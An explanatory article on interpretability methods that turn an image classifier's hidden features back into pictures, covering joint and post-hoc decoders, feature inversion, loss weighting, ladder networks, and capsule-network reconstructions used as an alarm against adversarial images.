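# Making a classifier's hidden features visible: decoders trained with the network and inversion after training

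## Hidden features and the ways to turn them into images

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a picture, such as "tree frog" or "pool table", from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Between the picture and the label, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers that people cannot read. One way to study a network is to turn those numbers back into pictures. Some researchers train a second network alongside the classifier to do this. Others work backwards from the numbers after the classifier is trained.

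### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list x of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue). AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used in much of the early work in this area, passes x through eight layers. The first five are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, and a filter gives a large value wherever the input matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The last three are fully connected, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. Between these sums, a rectifier replaces negative values with zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

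The hidden features of an image at a given layer, written h, are the numbers the network computes at that layer. AlexNet's final layer produces 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for each category. Several of the studies below treat these scores as hidden features too.

*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, explains how the scores become a training signal. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss, which measures how wrong the answer was, is the cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. Here it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is.

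Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, working backwards from the loss through the layers (backpropagation). It then adjusts all the weights, about 60 million in AlexNet, slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process with more images.

The cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. It has no term that rewards or penalises keeping the colour of the frog or the position of the leaf it sits on. So we can't deduce from the training objective what h retains about the picture, and have to examine h to find out.

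### Encoders, decoders and preimages

The layers from x to h form the encoder, a function f with h = f(x). A decoder is a network that maps h back to an image. An encoder and decoder trained together only to make the output match the input form an autoencoder. The reconstruction loss measures the mismatch, usually as the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of the two images.

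A classifier's encoder generally has no exact inverse. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, name the rectifier and pooling as reasons why different inputs can end up with the same features even a few layers in. For example, max pooling outputs 7 for a window that holds 7, 3, 1 and 0 and for one that holds 0, 7, 2 and 5. Any input that produces a given h is a preimage of h, and there may be a great many. A change to the input that leaves h the same is an invariance.

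The number of values in h doesn't show how much information about the image has been lost. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an encoder that turns a 224 × 224 colour image into a 14 × 14 × 768 block of features. The image and the block each contain 150,528 numbers, but two different photographs could still produce the same features, or features too close to tell apart.

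Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) give an early picture of a set of preimages in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They took the 1,000 class scores that a close copy of AlexNet computed for one photograph and searched for images that would produce nearly the same scores. The five images they show look different from one another but produce practically equivalent scores. Because the scores match only approximately, these are strictly near-preimages, as are nearly all the "preimages" in this literature.

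### Four routes from features to a picture

A readout is any image made from hidden features in order to inspect them. It depends on the procedure used to make it as well as on the features. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, write this procedure as a map π from features to the signal one wants to recover, and count features h as a representation of a signal s whenever π(h) = s. Under that definition, many different h can represent the same image. In the lower and middle layers of the classifier VGG19, they added noise until the features had moved 0.7 in correlation distance (one minus the correlation coefficient) from their original values, and could still recover the input to within 0.1.

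Most methods also use an image prior, which is a set of assumptions about how images look, independent of the features. The prior may be an explicit rule, such as a preference for smooth patches, or something a decoder learns from its training images.

| Route | What goes in | Trained or searched | Classifier altered? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decoder | Labelled images during training; then the h of one image | The weights of encoder, classifier and decoder together | Yes, reconstruction error changes the encoder | What can a decoder recover from features that training shaped partly for recovery? |
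| Post-hoc decoder | Pairs of h and image from a finished classifier; then the h of one image | The decoder's weights only | No | What do images with these features look like on average? |
| Feature inversion by optimisation | The h of one image, plus an image prior | The pixels of one image | No | What is one image that would produce these features? |
| Activation maximisation | The choice of a unit, channel or class, plus an image prior | The pixels of one image | No | What kind of input drives this unit or score highest? |

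Unlike the other methods, a joint decoder changes the network it is meant to explain. *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks* (Rathjens and Wiskott, 2024) describes such a network, in which one hidden layer feeds both a classifier and a decoder, and the encoder trains on a weighted mix of their errors. The decoder's readouts are faithful to the jointly trained network, but they may not describe the classifier that would have resulted from training without the decoder.

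Training a post-hoc decoder leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder on the features of each layer of an already trained AlexNet. The decoder for the last layer takes the 1,000 class scores and outputs a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels.

Dosovitskiy and Brox stress that training the decoder minimises an error between images, whereas inversion by optimisation minimises an error between features. The difference is easy to miss because both methods start from the same h and end with an image. Inversion by optimisation runs random noise through the classifier, compares the resulting features with the target h, and adjusts the pixels until the two agree, while the prior keeps the image plausible. This makes it slower than the decoder, which takes about 5 milliseconds for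 a single pass by Dosovitskiy and Brox's figures, against a reported 6 seconds per image for the search. More importantly, the difference in what they minimise means that the two methods return different kinds of image, even when both work perfectly.

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) uses the same objective and algorithm for inversion and activation maximisation, changing only the loss term. The loss is the distance to a target h for inversion and the negative of one chosen feature for activation maximisation. Google's DeepDream images made a related technique famous in 2015. Activation maximisation doesn't need a photograph as input, so the resulting image gives information about a unit or a class and has no original to be compared with.

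### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose a decoder receives h and must output a value a for one pixel. Several images are compatible with h, and in them the pixel takes different values x. Write m for the average of those values, E[x|h], where each image counts according to how common it is. Expanding the square gives

E[(x − a)² | h] = E[(x − m)² | h] + (m − a)²

because the cross term contains the average of x − m, which is zero. The decoder has no influence on the first term on the right, which is the spread of the pixel among the compatible images. It can bring the second to zero by outputting a = m. The same holds for every pixel, so the best possible decoder under squared error outputs the pixel-by-pixel average of all images compatible with the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image. A real decoder, with limited size and training data, only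 approximates it.

If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given h, a decoder that outputs a has an expected squared error of ½a² + ½(1 − a)². This is smallest for grey, a = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A generator that picks black or white by tossing a coin has an expected error of 0.5, because it is wrong half the time and each wrong answer has an error of 1. The grey decoder therefore has the lower error, even though the pixel is not grey in any image compatible with h.

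Blur is the same effect spread over neighbouring pixels. Suppose h tells the decoder that a row of five pixels is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, but not which of the four gaps the edge falls in. If all four are equally likely, the decoder outputs the averages 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which form a smooth ramp even though every row compatible with h has a hard edge. Blau and Michaeli show this with handwritten digits under heavy noise, where the estimate with the lowest squared error is a smear that resembles no digit in the collection. They study image restoration, where a noisy image takes the place of h, but the mathematics is the same.

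Because the average runs over images as they occur in the training set, it can also contain information that h does not. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to reconstruct colour photographs from hand-designed features computed on greyscale versions, which held no colour information. The decoders still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, since grass-like texture, for example, is green in most images. They left areas grey in some pictures of people, which is what averaging over clothes of every colour would produce, and occasionally chose a wrong colour.

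Blur can therefore mean that the features do not determine some details of the image, and Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the amount of blur as a measure of invariance. This interpretation is reliable only with a good decoder, since a weak one also blurs details that h determines. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, address this by training a reference autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder have the same architecture but are trained only to reconstruct. They attribute lost detail to the classifier only if the reference autoencoder preserves it.

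### What a sharp image costs

The factor of two between 0.25 and 0.5 holds in general. Blau and Michaeli prove that drawing an image at random from those compatible with the observation, in proportion to their probability, always gives exactly twice the minimum squared error. The true image and the drawn one vary independently around the same average, so their variances add. But the drawn images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

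Always choosing the most probable value also gives a sharp image, as a random draw does. If a pixel is white with probability 0.9, the decoder outputs 0.9 with an error of 0.09, a random draw has an error of 0.18, and a rule that always answers "white" has an error of 0.1. But that rule never shows black, even though the pixel is black in one compatible image in ten. In the digit experiment, about one image in eleven was blank, and a rule that picked the single most probable image returned more blanks as the noise grew.

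A method can also give up some realism for a lower error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates a formula of Freirich and colleagues, D = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*. D is the smallest squared error any method can reach when the distribution of its outputs may be at most a distance P from that of real images. D* is the error of the average, and P* is the distance between the distribution of the averages and that of real images. If, for every picture, h leaves our pixel equally likely to be black or white, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5. Perfect realism (P = 0) then gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as before. A method that outputs dark grey (0.25) or light grey (0.75) at random is halfway to perfect realism, at P = 0.25, with an error of 0.3125.

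Blau and Michaeli prove that the conflict exists for any measure of accuracy, not just squared error, though in their tests it tended to be milder for measures that track the content of images. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) similarly uses information theory to show that as restored images come closer to the statistics of real ones, uncertainty about how they differ from the originals increases.

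*Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) shows how detail can appear in an image without any new information. The method restores damaged photographs of faces in two steps. One network estimates the average of the possible original images, which is typically too smooth. A second network, trained on many pairs of smooth estimates and real photographs, then turns that estimate into a crisp face. In use, the second network receives only the smooth image and a little random noise, so any eyelashes and skin texture it adds are typical of the faces it trained on and may not match those of the person in the picture.

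## Training a decoder and a classifier on the same features

To train a joint decoder, an engineer first picks a layer of the classifier. The layers after it, which compute the class scores, form the classification head. The head and the decoder both take the chosen layer's features, h, as input, as in Rathjens and Wiskott's networks. This arrangement is also called a supervised autoencoder.

### One training step

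Each step uses a small batch of labelled images.

1. The encoder computes h for each image x.
2. The head computes class scores from h, and the decoder computes an image from the same h.
3. The training program computes the classification loss L_cls from the scores and labels, and the reconstruction loss L_rec from the two images. It combines them into L = λ·L_rec + (1 − λ)·L_cls, where the loss weight λ lies between 0 and 1.
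4. Backpropagation gives the gradient of L for every weight, and the program updates the weights of all three parts.

Some researchers add the two losses without weights, as in the objective that *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes from earlier work. This is the same as setting λ = 0.5, apart from a factor of two.

The decoder's weights have no effect on the class scores, so their gradient comes from L_rec alone. The head's gradient likewise comes from L_cls alone. But the encoder's weights affect both losses, because both depend on h. The gradient that arrives at h is

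λ · ∂L_rec/∂h + (1 − λ) · ∂L_cls/∂h

where ∂L_rec/∂h lists how fast the reconstruction loss rises as each number in h rises. Backpropagation then carries this single sum down through the encoder.

Suppose the reconstruction gradient for one of the numbers in h is −0.6 and the classification gradient is +0.1. Raising the number would reduce the reconstruction loss and slightly increase the classification loss. With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum of the gradients is −0.30 + 0.05 = −0.25, so training pushes the number up. With λ = 0.1, the sum is −0.06 + 0.09 = 0.03, so training pushes it down.

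*MUSE* (Yang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The encoder learned to support both image reconstruction and the matching of images to text, with matching taking the place of classification. When the two tasks shared all the encoder's weights, the cosine was −0.15, which Yang and colleagues call a severe conflict. The angle between the gradients was about 99 degrees, a meaningful difference because two unrelated gradients over millions of weights would almost always be very close to 90 degrees apart.

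### Blocking the decoder's gradient

A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat h as constant when computing the decoder's gradient. The decoder still receives h and learns from its errors, but the term λ · ∂L_rec/∂h disappears from the sum above, so only the classification loss trains the encoder. Apart from a constant factor in the step size, the classifier learns exactly as it would without a decoder.

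Rathjens and Wiskott get the same result by setting λ to 0. This works because they apply the weighted loss only to the encoder. The decoder minimises the unweighted reconstruction loss and the head minimises the unweighted classification loss, each with its own optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into weight changes). If they had trained every part on the weighted loss, λ = 0 would have multiplied the decoder's gradient by zero, and the decoder would have kept its random starting weights.

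*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) trains classifiers to separate the features that determine a label, such as age in photographs of faces, from features that only tend to accompany it, such as gender. It also trains a decoder alongside them at every iteration, purely for visualisation, and no gradient passes between the decoder and the classifiers. The paper suggests this independence as a reason some of the reconstructed faces look blurry or lack variety.

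A decoder behind a stop-gradient is similar to a post-hoc decoder, except that its training starts earlier. It can produce images while the classifier is still learning, but the features it receives keep changing, so it may lag behind the encoder. Training it a little longer after the classifier's weights stop changing should remove the lag.

Training can also block the gradient for only part of the encoder. Yang and colleagues let the training signals for image structure change the weights that determine which parts of an image exchange information, while the text-matching task changes the weights that determine what information they pass on. A stop-gradient keeps the reconstruction loss from affecting the text-matching branch. The cosine then rose to +0.04, so the conflict had almost disappeared.

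### Brightness and shape in one hidden unit

A small example shows why the two losses can conflict at all, and why the result can depend so sharply on λ.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, brightness b and shape s, drawn independently from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions with mean zero. The variance is 9 for brightness and 1 for shape. The task is to predict s, with squared error as the task loss instead of cross-entropy. The encoder has one linear unit, h = u·b + v·s, and the head and decoder are the best possible linear functions of h.

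Because b and s are independent, the variance of h is 9u² + v². Let p = 9u²/(9u² + v²) be the share of this variance that comes from brightness. Then p is 0 when h encodes only shape and 1 when it encodes only brightness.

The best linear prediction of one quantity from another removes a fraction of its variance equal to their squared correlation. The squared correlation with h is p for brightness and 1 − p for shape. This leaves an error of 9(1 − p) in brightness and p in shape. The decoder must recover both and the head only needs shape, so

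L_rec = 9(1 − p) + p = 9 − 8p

L_task = p

L = λ(9 − 8p) + (1 − λ)p = 9λ + p(1 − 9λ)

For a given λ, L is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The best code is pure shape when λ is below 1/9, because the line slopes upwards, and pure brightness when λ is above 1/9, because it slopes downwards. When λ is exactly 1/9, L equals 1 for every p.

| λ | L for pure shape | L for pure brightness | Best code | Its reconstruction loss | Its task loss |
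|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | Shape | 9 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | Shape | 9 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.08 | 1 | Brightness | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 1 | Brightness | 1 | 1 |

Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the task loss from 0 to 1, which equals the variance of shape. At that loss, the head does no better than if it always output zero.

This happens because there is only one unit to share. Storing brightness lowers the reconstruction loss by 9, which lowers the total loss by 9λ. Storing shape lowers both losses by 1, which lowers the total by λ + (1 − λ) = 1. The best code stores whichever feature lowers the total more. If brightness had a variance of V instead of 9, the switch would come at λ = 1/V, and for V below 1 the best code would store only shape at every λ. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that learn without labels,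 finding that reconstruction suits data whose irrelevant features are weak and does worse when they are strong.

With two units, the encoder can store brightness in one and shape in the other. Both losses are then zero, so λ no longer matters. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for linear networks with several prediction tasks. If there are at least as many shared units as tasks, every task can reach its own optimum at once, whatever the weights. With fewer units the tasks compete, and Hu and colleagues prove that in general no choice of weights produces some of the balanced compromises. Our one-unit code is a mild example. A half-and-half code (p = 0.5) has a reconstruction loss of 5 and a task loss of 0.5, which someone might reasonably prefer to either extreme. But no λ makes it the only best choice, since even at λ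 = 1/9 every other value of p does equally well.

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) solve the linear problem for any number of inputs, units and targets. With no weight on reconstruction, the solution is ordinary least squares, which gives the best linear prediction of the labels. As the weight on reconstruction grows without limit, the solution approaches principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most. The weight matters unless the task needs those same directions. They also prove that the linear analysis holds for a very flexible non-linear encoder, as long as the head and decoder stay linear.

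Photographs seem to resemble the brightness example. Balestriero and LeCun filtered a collection of small photographs in two ways and trained a classifier on each version. The classifier reached 45% accuracy on new images when they kept the directions that explain the most pixel variance, 90% of the total, and 55% when they kept low-variance directions that explain only 20%. For images without backgrounds, however, classification and reconstruction largely needed the same directions, even with a code a fifth the size of the input. An experiment on handwritten digits may therefore understate how much the two tasks conflict on photographs.

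### Layer, code size and decoder strength

The choice of layer determines which weights the decoder's error can change. A decoder attached to the fifth layer of AlexNet sends its gradient into layers one to five. Only the classification loss trains the last three layers, although training the decoder also changes their inputs. *DualToken* (2025) uses this to reduce the conflict by training an encoder's shallow layers for reconstruction and its deep layers for meaning. The paper reports very little damage to the deep layers' abilities, provided a simple constraint limits how much their features change. The drawback for explaining a classifier is that a shallow layer's readout shows information that later layers may largely discard.

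*Gradient-Based Latent Decomposition Reveals Mechanisms of Feature Degradation in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) instead attaches two classification heads and a decoder to the network's narrowest layer. Its encoder compresses a 256 × 256 pixel region of a mammogram into a code of 256 numbers. From this code, one head predicts whether a lesion is a mass or a calcification, the other predicts whether it is benign or malignant, and the decoder reconstructs the region. The reconstruction therefore reflects the same numbers that the diagnosis depends on, but these numbers have to serve all three tasks.

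A larger h makes room for both tasks, as the second unit did in the example, though the two tasks need different amounts. Rathjens and Wiskott trained fully connected networks on images of digits and clothing with codes of 3 to 512 numbers. Networks trained only to classify were at or near their best accuracy with about four numbers, whereas reconstruction kept improving as the code grew. This makes sense because a few numbers are enough to tell ten classes apart but not to record the slant and thickness of every stroke.

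Large encoders may avoid the conflict altogether. In *OpenVision 3*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) train one encoder for reconstruction, with a weight of 0.5, and for matching and captioning images, with a weight of 1. They report that each objective helps the other, which is hard to reconcile with the opposing gradients that Yang and colleagues measured. One possible explanation is that their encoder starts from the features of an existing autoencoder rather than from pixels. Those features already keep nearly all the visible detail in compact form, and Zhang and colleagues consider starting from them critical.

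The decoder's strength determines the form in which h must hold the information. A linear decoder can recover only what a weighted sum of the features can express, so training on its error pushes the encoder to store properties such as brightness in that form. A deeper decoder can recover information from more complicated arrangements, which leaves the encoder freer to learn features that suit the classification head.

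A deeper decoder doesn't guarantee a better picture. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trained decoders on the features of several already trained encoders, using images of a robot at work. For two of the encoders, 12-layer decoders gave poor results, and 24-layer decoders still blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects around it. The encoders' weights were fixed, whereas in joint training these errors would have changed the encoder until it kept more of the missing detail. Rathjens and Wiskott found that at λ = 0 their medium-sized networks reconstructed digits and clothing better than their large ones, but they changed the size of the encoder, head and decoder together, so the decoder may not be the cause.

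### Why the same λ can mean different things

A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the program calculates the reconstruction loss. In the brightness example, L_rec was the sum of the errors in the two coordinates. If we take their average instead, L_rec is (9 − 8p)/2 and the total becomes

L = 4.5λ + p(1 − 5λ)

so the switch from shape to brightness comes at λ = 1/5 instead of 1/9. With λ = 0.15, the summed loss gives a code of pure brightness and the averaged loss gives a code of pure shape.

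The discrepancy grows with the size of the image. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the sum is 150,528 times the average, so training with λ = 0.9 on the averaged error gives the same balance as training with λ of about 0.00006 on the summed error. The balance also depends on the range of the pixel values, because storing brightness as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared error by 65,025.

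Published weights therefore vary widely. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning*, a 2015 paper on handwritten digits, got its best results when the reconstruction loss, averaged over pixels, had 500 times the weight of the classification loss (λ ≈ 0.998). In *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification*, Listone and Murano (2025) gave classification 50 times the weight of reconstruction (λ ≈ 0.02, leaving aside two further terms in their loss) to stop the reconstruction loss from dominating. We can't conclude from these weights that reconstruction had more influence on the digit network than on the melanoma network. The sizes of the two weighted gradients at h, where they meet, would be a better guide.

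### Ladder networks and their forerunners

Researchers added reconstruction to supervised training to improve accuracy long before anyone used it to explain a classifier. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* traces the idea to Suddarth and Kergosien, who in 1990 proposed training a network on an extra task so that the shared features would generalise better. Hinton and Salakhutdinov suggested in 2006 that the extra task could be modelling the inputs themselves. In 2008 Ranzato and Szummer used reconstruction to help classify documents, training one layer at a time.

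An ordinary autoencoder combines poorly with a classifier because all the information the decoder uses has to pass through the top layer. With handwritten digits, for example, the position of every pen stroke takes up room that the classifier could use for more relevant features. The 2015 paper addressed this by adding lateral connections, which link each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer at the same level. Fine detail can then pass between the lower layers, so the top layer doesn't have to carry it. The network was also a denoising autoencoder, trained to output a clean image from a noisy one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this extra task reduced the test error from 0.89% to 0.68%.

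In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues (2015) extended the denoising to every layer. In each training step the encoder runs twice, once on the clean image and once with random noise added to the image and to each layer's features. The decoder works down from the top layer. At each level it combines the noisy features from the lateral connection with a prediction from the level above, and the loss compares the result with the same layer's features from the clean run.

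For Gaussian features and noise, the best combination of the noisy value and the prediction from above is a weighted average. The noisy value has weight v = σ_z²/(σ_z² + σ_n²), where σ_z² is the variance of the feature and σ_n² is the variance of the noise, and the prediction has weight 1 − v. For example, if σ_z² = 4, σ_n² = 1, the noisy value is 3 and the prediction is 1, then v = 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

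When a decoder reconstructs the encoder's own features, the encoder could make the task trivial by outputting the same constant for every input. This problem doesn't arise when the decoder reconstructs pixels, because the encoder can't change them. Ladder networks prevent it by normalizing each feature to a fixed mean and spread across the batch.

Because reconstruction needs no labels, a ladder network can also learn from unlabelled images. With labels for only 100 of the MNIST training images, Rasmus and colleagues reduced the test error from 21.74% to 1.06%. With all the labels, they reduced it from 0.80% to 0.57%. A version that reconstructed only the pixels did almost as well, with test errors of 1.09% and 0.59%. The 100-label results are somewhat too favourable because the researchers tuned the method's settings on 10,000 further labelled images, which they acknowledge nobody with just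 100 labels could do. They estimate that the decoder roughly triples the computation in each training step.

Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, removed or replaced the network's components one by one and found that reconstruction was not the only source of the improvement. When labels were scarce, the lateral connections contributed most, followed by the noise. With more labels, the lateral connections and the reconstruction loss mattered less, and most of the remaining gain came from the noise.

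The lateral connections also make a ladder network's decoder a poor tool for finding out what the top layer holds. The decoder can take the position of a pen stroke from the first layer, so a sharp reconstruction doesn't show that the top layer holds that position. A decoder meant for reading h has to get all its information about the image from h, as the decoder in a capsule network (2017) does.

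## What a joint decoder lets people see

A joint decoder can show what the hidden features retain about one image, what a single feature controls, or what the network has stored about a whole class. Most of the evidence comes from small pictures of digits, clothes and house numbers, in which one object fills most of the frame.

### Reconstructing one input

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built a digit classifier that uses capsules, which are groups of units whose outputs form a vector. The last layer has ten capsules, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Each outputs 16 numbers, so h has 160 numbers. The length of a capsule's vector represents the probability that its digit is in the image, and the direction represents what the digit looks like, such as its slant or stroke thickness.

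A squashing function keeps every length below 1. It takes a vector of length r and returns one of length r²/(1 + r²) that points the same way, so lengths of 1/3, 1 and 3 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The classification loss is zero when the correct digit's capsule has a length of at least 0.9 and all the others have lengths of at most 0.1.

Before decoding, a step called masking sets 144 of the 160 numbers to zero and leaves only one capsule's vector. Masking keeps the correct digit's capsule during training and normally keeps the one with the longest vector when the network classifies a new image. The decoder has three fully connected layers and outputs an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Sabour and colleagues add up the squared errors of all 784 pixels and multiply the sum by 0.0005 so that reconstruction doesn't dominate the training. This weight is larger than it looks, because multiplying the sum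 by 0.0005 is the same as multiplying the mean squared error by 0.392.

The readouts keep many details of the handwriting and smooth out noise. The most interesting ones come from a test image labeled 5 that the network classifies as a 3. Sabour and colleagues decoded it from the capsule for 5, which produced a 5, and from the capsule for 3, which produced a 3. They present the pair as an explanation of the error, since the same pen strokes fit a plausible version of either digit.

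A second sensible picture probably reflects an ambiguous input. It could have another cause, because the position of the 16 non-zero numbers already identifies the digit to draw, so the decoder might draw a reasonable 5 from almost anything in the capsule for 5. But when *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) decoded all ten capsules for ordinary digits, usually only the correct capsule gave a sensible picture.

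Sabour and colleagues' experiment with overlapping digits supports this. They trained a network on 36 × 36 pixel images of two digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. Decoding the two longest capsule vectors one at a time separated the digits, and the decoder could assign a pixel to both where the strokes crossed. They also decoded capsules for digits that were neither in the image nor predicted. From an image of a 5 and a 0, for example, the capsule for 7 did not produce a 7. These are a handful of examples, not a measured rate, but they suggest that the decoder can't draw an arbitrary digit regardless of the image.

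### An alarm for altered images

An adversarial image is one altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Frosst and colleagues altered images of a 6 and a 9 so that a capsule network classified them as 1. When they decoded the winning capsule, the readouts looked more like a 1 than the altered images did. A person comparing the readout with the input could see that something was wrong, and a program can make the same comparison.

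Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, turned this into an alarm. The program decodes the capsule of the predicted class, measures the Euclidean distance between the readout and the input, and flags the image if the distance is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances for unaltered validation images, so about 5% of ordinary images cause a false alarm. Setting up the alarm requires no examples of attacks.

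They first tried standard attacks, giving the attacker full access to the network's weights. One of these, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the classification loss, keeping each pixel's total change within a fixed limit. On handwritten digits it changed the capsule network's label in 99% of attempts, and the alarm caught essentially all of them. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image as a whole, changed the label every time, and the alarm missed 19% of attempts.

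Qin and colleagues also built the alarm into an ordinary convolutional network, without capsules, by dividing the last hidden layer into one group of units per class and decoding only the predicted class's group. The Carlini-Wagner attack went undetected in 28% of attempts, compared with 63% when the decoder received the whole layer. Restricting the decoder to one class seems to help because the readout has to look like that class, which makes a wrong label easier to notice.

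An attacker who knows about the alarm can try to satisfy it. Qin and colleagues designed such an attack, which alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels to push the classifier towards a wrong class. The second changes them to bring the image closer to its own readout. They tuned the balance between the steps to find the worst case for each network. The results for the capsule network were:

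| Images | Attacker chooses the wrong class: label changed | and alarm silent | Any wrong class will do: label changed | and alarm silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.7% | 33.7% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| Clothing | 53.7% | 29.8% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | 82.0% | 79.2% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Avoiding the alarm makes the attack harder on digits, where the share of all attempts that succeed falls from 99% to 88% when any wrong class counts as a success. But on colour photographs of house numbers, the alarm gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. The convolutional networks did worse than the capsule network on all three datasets.

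Qin and colleagues partly defend these numbers. In a random sample of successful attacks on house numbers, many of the images altered to fool the capsule network looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for. If a person would also call the altered image a 0, the network hasn't made a mistake and the alarm arguably shouldn't go off. This seems fair, but they only show examples and don't measure how often people would agree with the network, so we can't tell how much of the 79% this explains.

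The alarm looks more useful when nobody is trying to defeat it. Artificial fog made the capsule network misread 84% of digits, and the alarm caught practically all of these errors. The network misread 0.6% of clean digits, and 0.2% were misread without an alarm, so the alarm caught roughly two thirds of these mistakes. However, false alarms are several times as common as the mistakes.

The method is unlikely to work on larger photographs. It depends on pixel distance, which can be large even between pictures with similar content. Frosst and colleagues expected this to be a problem even for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs of animals and vehicles. Qin and colleagues applied the alarm to CIFAR-10 with a deeper decoder, but they doubt it would work on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs. The decoder also has to reconstruct the whole picture from the capsule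 of one class, and there is no obvious reason for a "dog" capsule to encode the sofa the dog is lying on.

Backgrounds also made classification harder. Sabour and colleagues combined seven capsule networks and still had an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, about what ordinary convolutional networks achieved when researchers first tried them on that dataset. They attribute this partly to backgrounds too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

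### Changing one feature at a time

A reconstruction shows that h retains a property, such as slant, but not where in h that property is stored. To find out, researchers use a feature traversal, in which they change one number in h, decode the result, and see how the picture changes.

Sabour and colleagues took the 16 numbers for a correctly identified digit and changed one of them by amounts from −0.25 to 0.25, in steps of 0.05, which gives a row of eleven decoded pictures. This range is wide compared with the numbers themselves, since a vector of length 1 spread evenly over 16 numbers would have entries of size 0.25 (16 × 0.25² = 1).

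One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled the thickness of the strokes or a local feature. In the digit 6, for example, one number controlled the length of the upper stroke and another controlled the size of the loop. Some numbers controlled several properties at once, such as size and thickness, or width and position.

The training objective doesn't rule out such mixtures. If one number held width plus thickness and another held width minus thickness, a decoder could recover both properties by adding and subtracting. The reconstruction loss would be no higher than if each property had its own number. So it is partly luck when a traversal changes only one property, and the name people give a dimension is their interpretation of a row of pictures.

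A traversal also doesn't show whether the classifier uses the property. In a capsule network, the class scores depend on the length of each vector, so the network can record the width of a 4 in the direction of its vector without affecting the scores. The decoder's error also trains the capsules, so some of what a traversal reveals may be there only because it reduces that error.

The size of the capsule also affects how easily people can see what each number does. Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, trained networks with capsules of 64, 112 and 160 numbers and found that changing one number had a very subtle effect on the picture. When they trained another network with capsules of only eight numbers and changed each number by up to 0.5 in either direction, the effects were easy to see, such as changes in the lean of a 9, the width of the lower loop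 of an 8 and the hook at the start of a 7. A small capsule probably has to put more of the variation between digits into each number.

These two groups also got different results on whether the decoder improves accuracy. Adding the reconstruction loss reduced Sabour and colleagues' test error on digits from 0.35% to 0.25%, averaged over three trials. Byerly and colleagues found no statistically significant difference with their capsule design, in ten trials of each version. Their network had other advantages, including more varied training images, which may have left less room for the decoder to improve accuracy.

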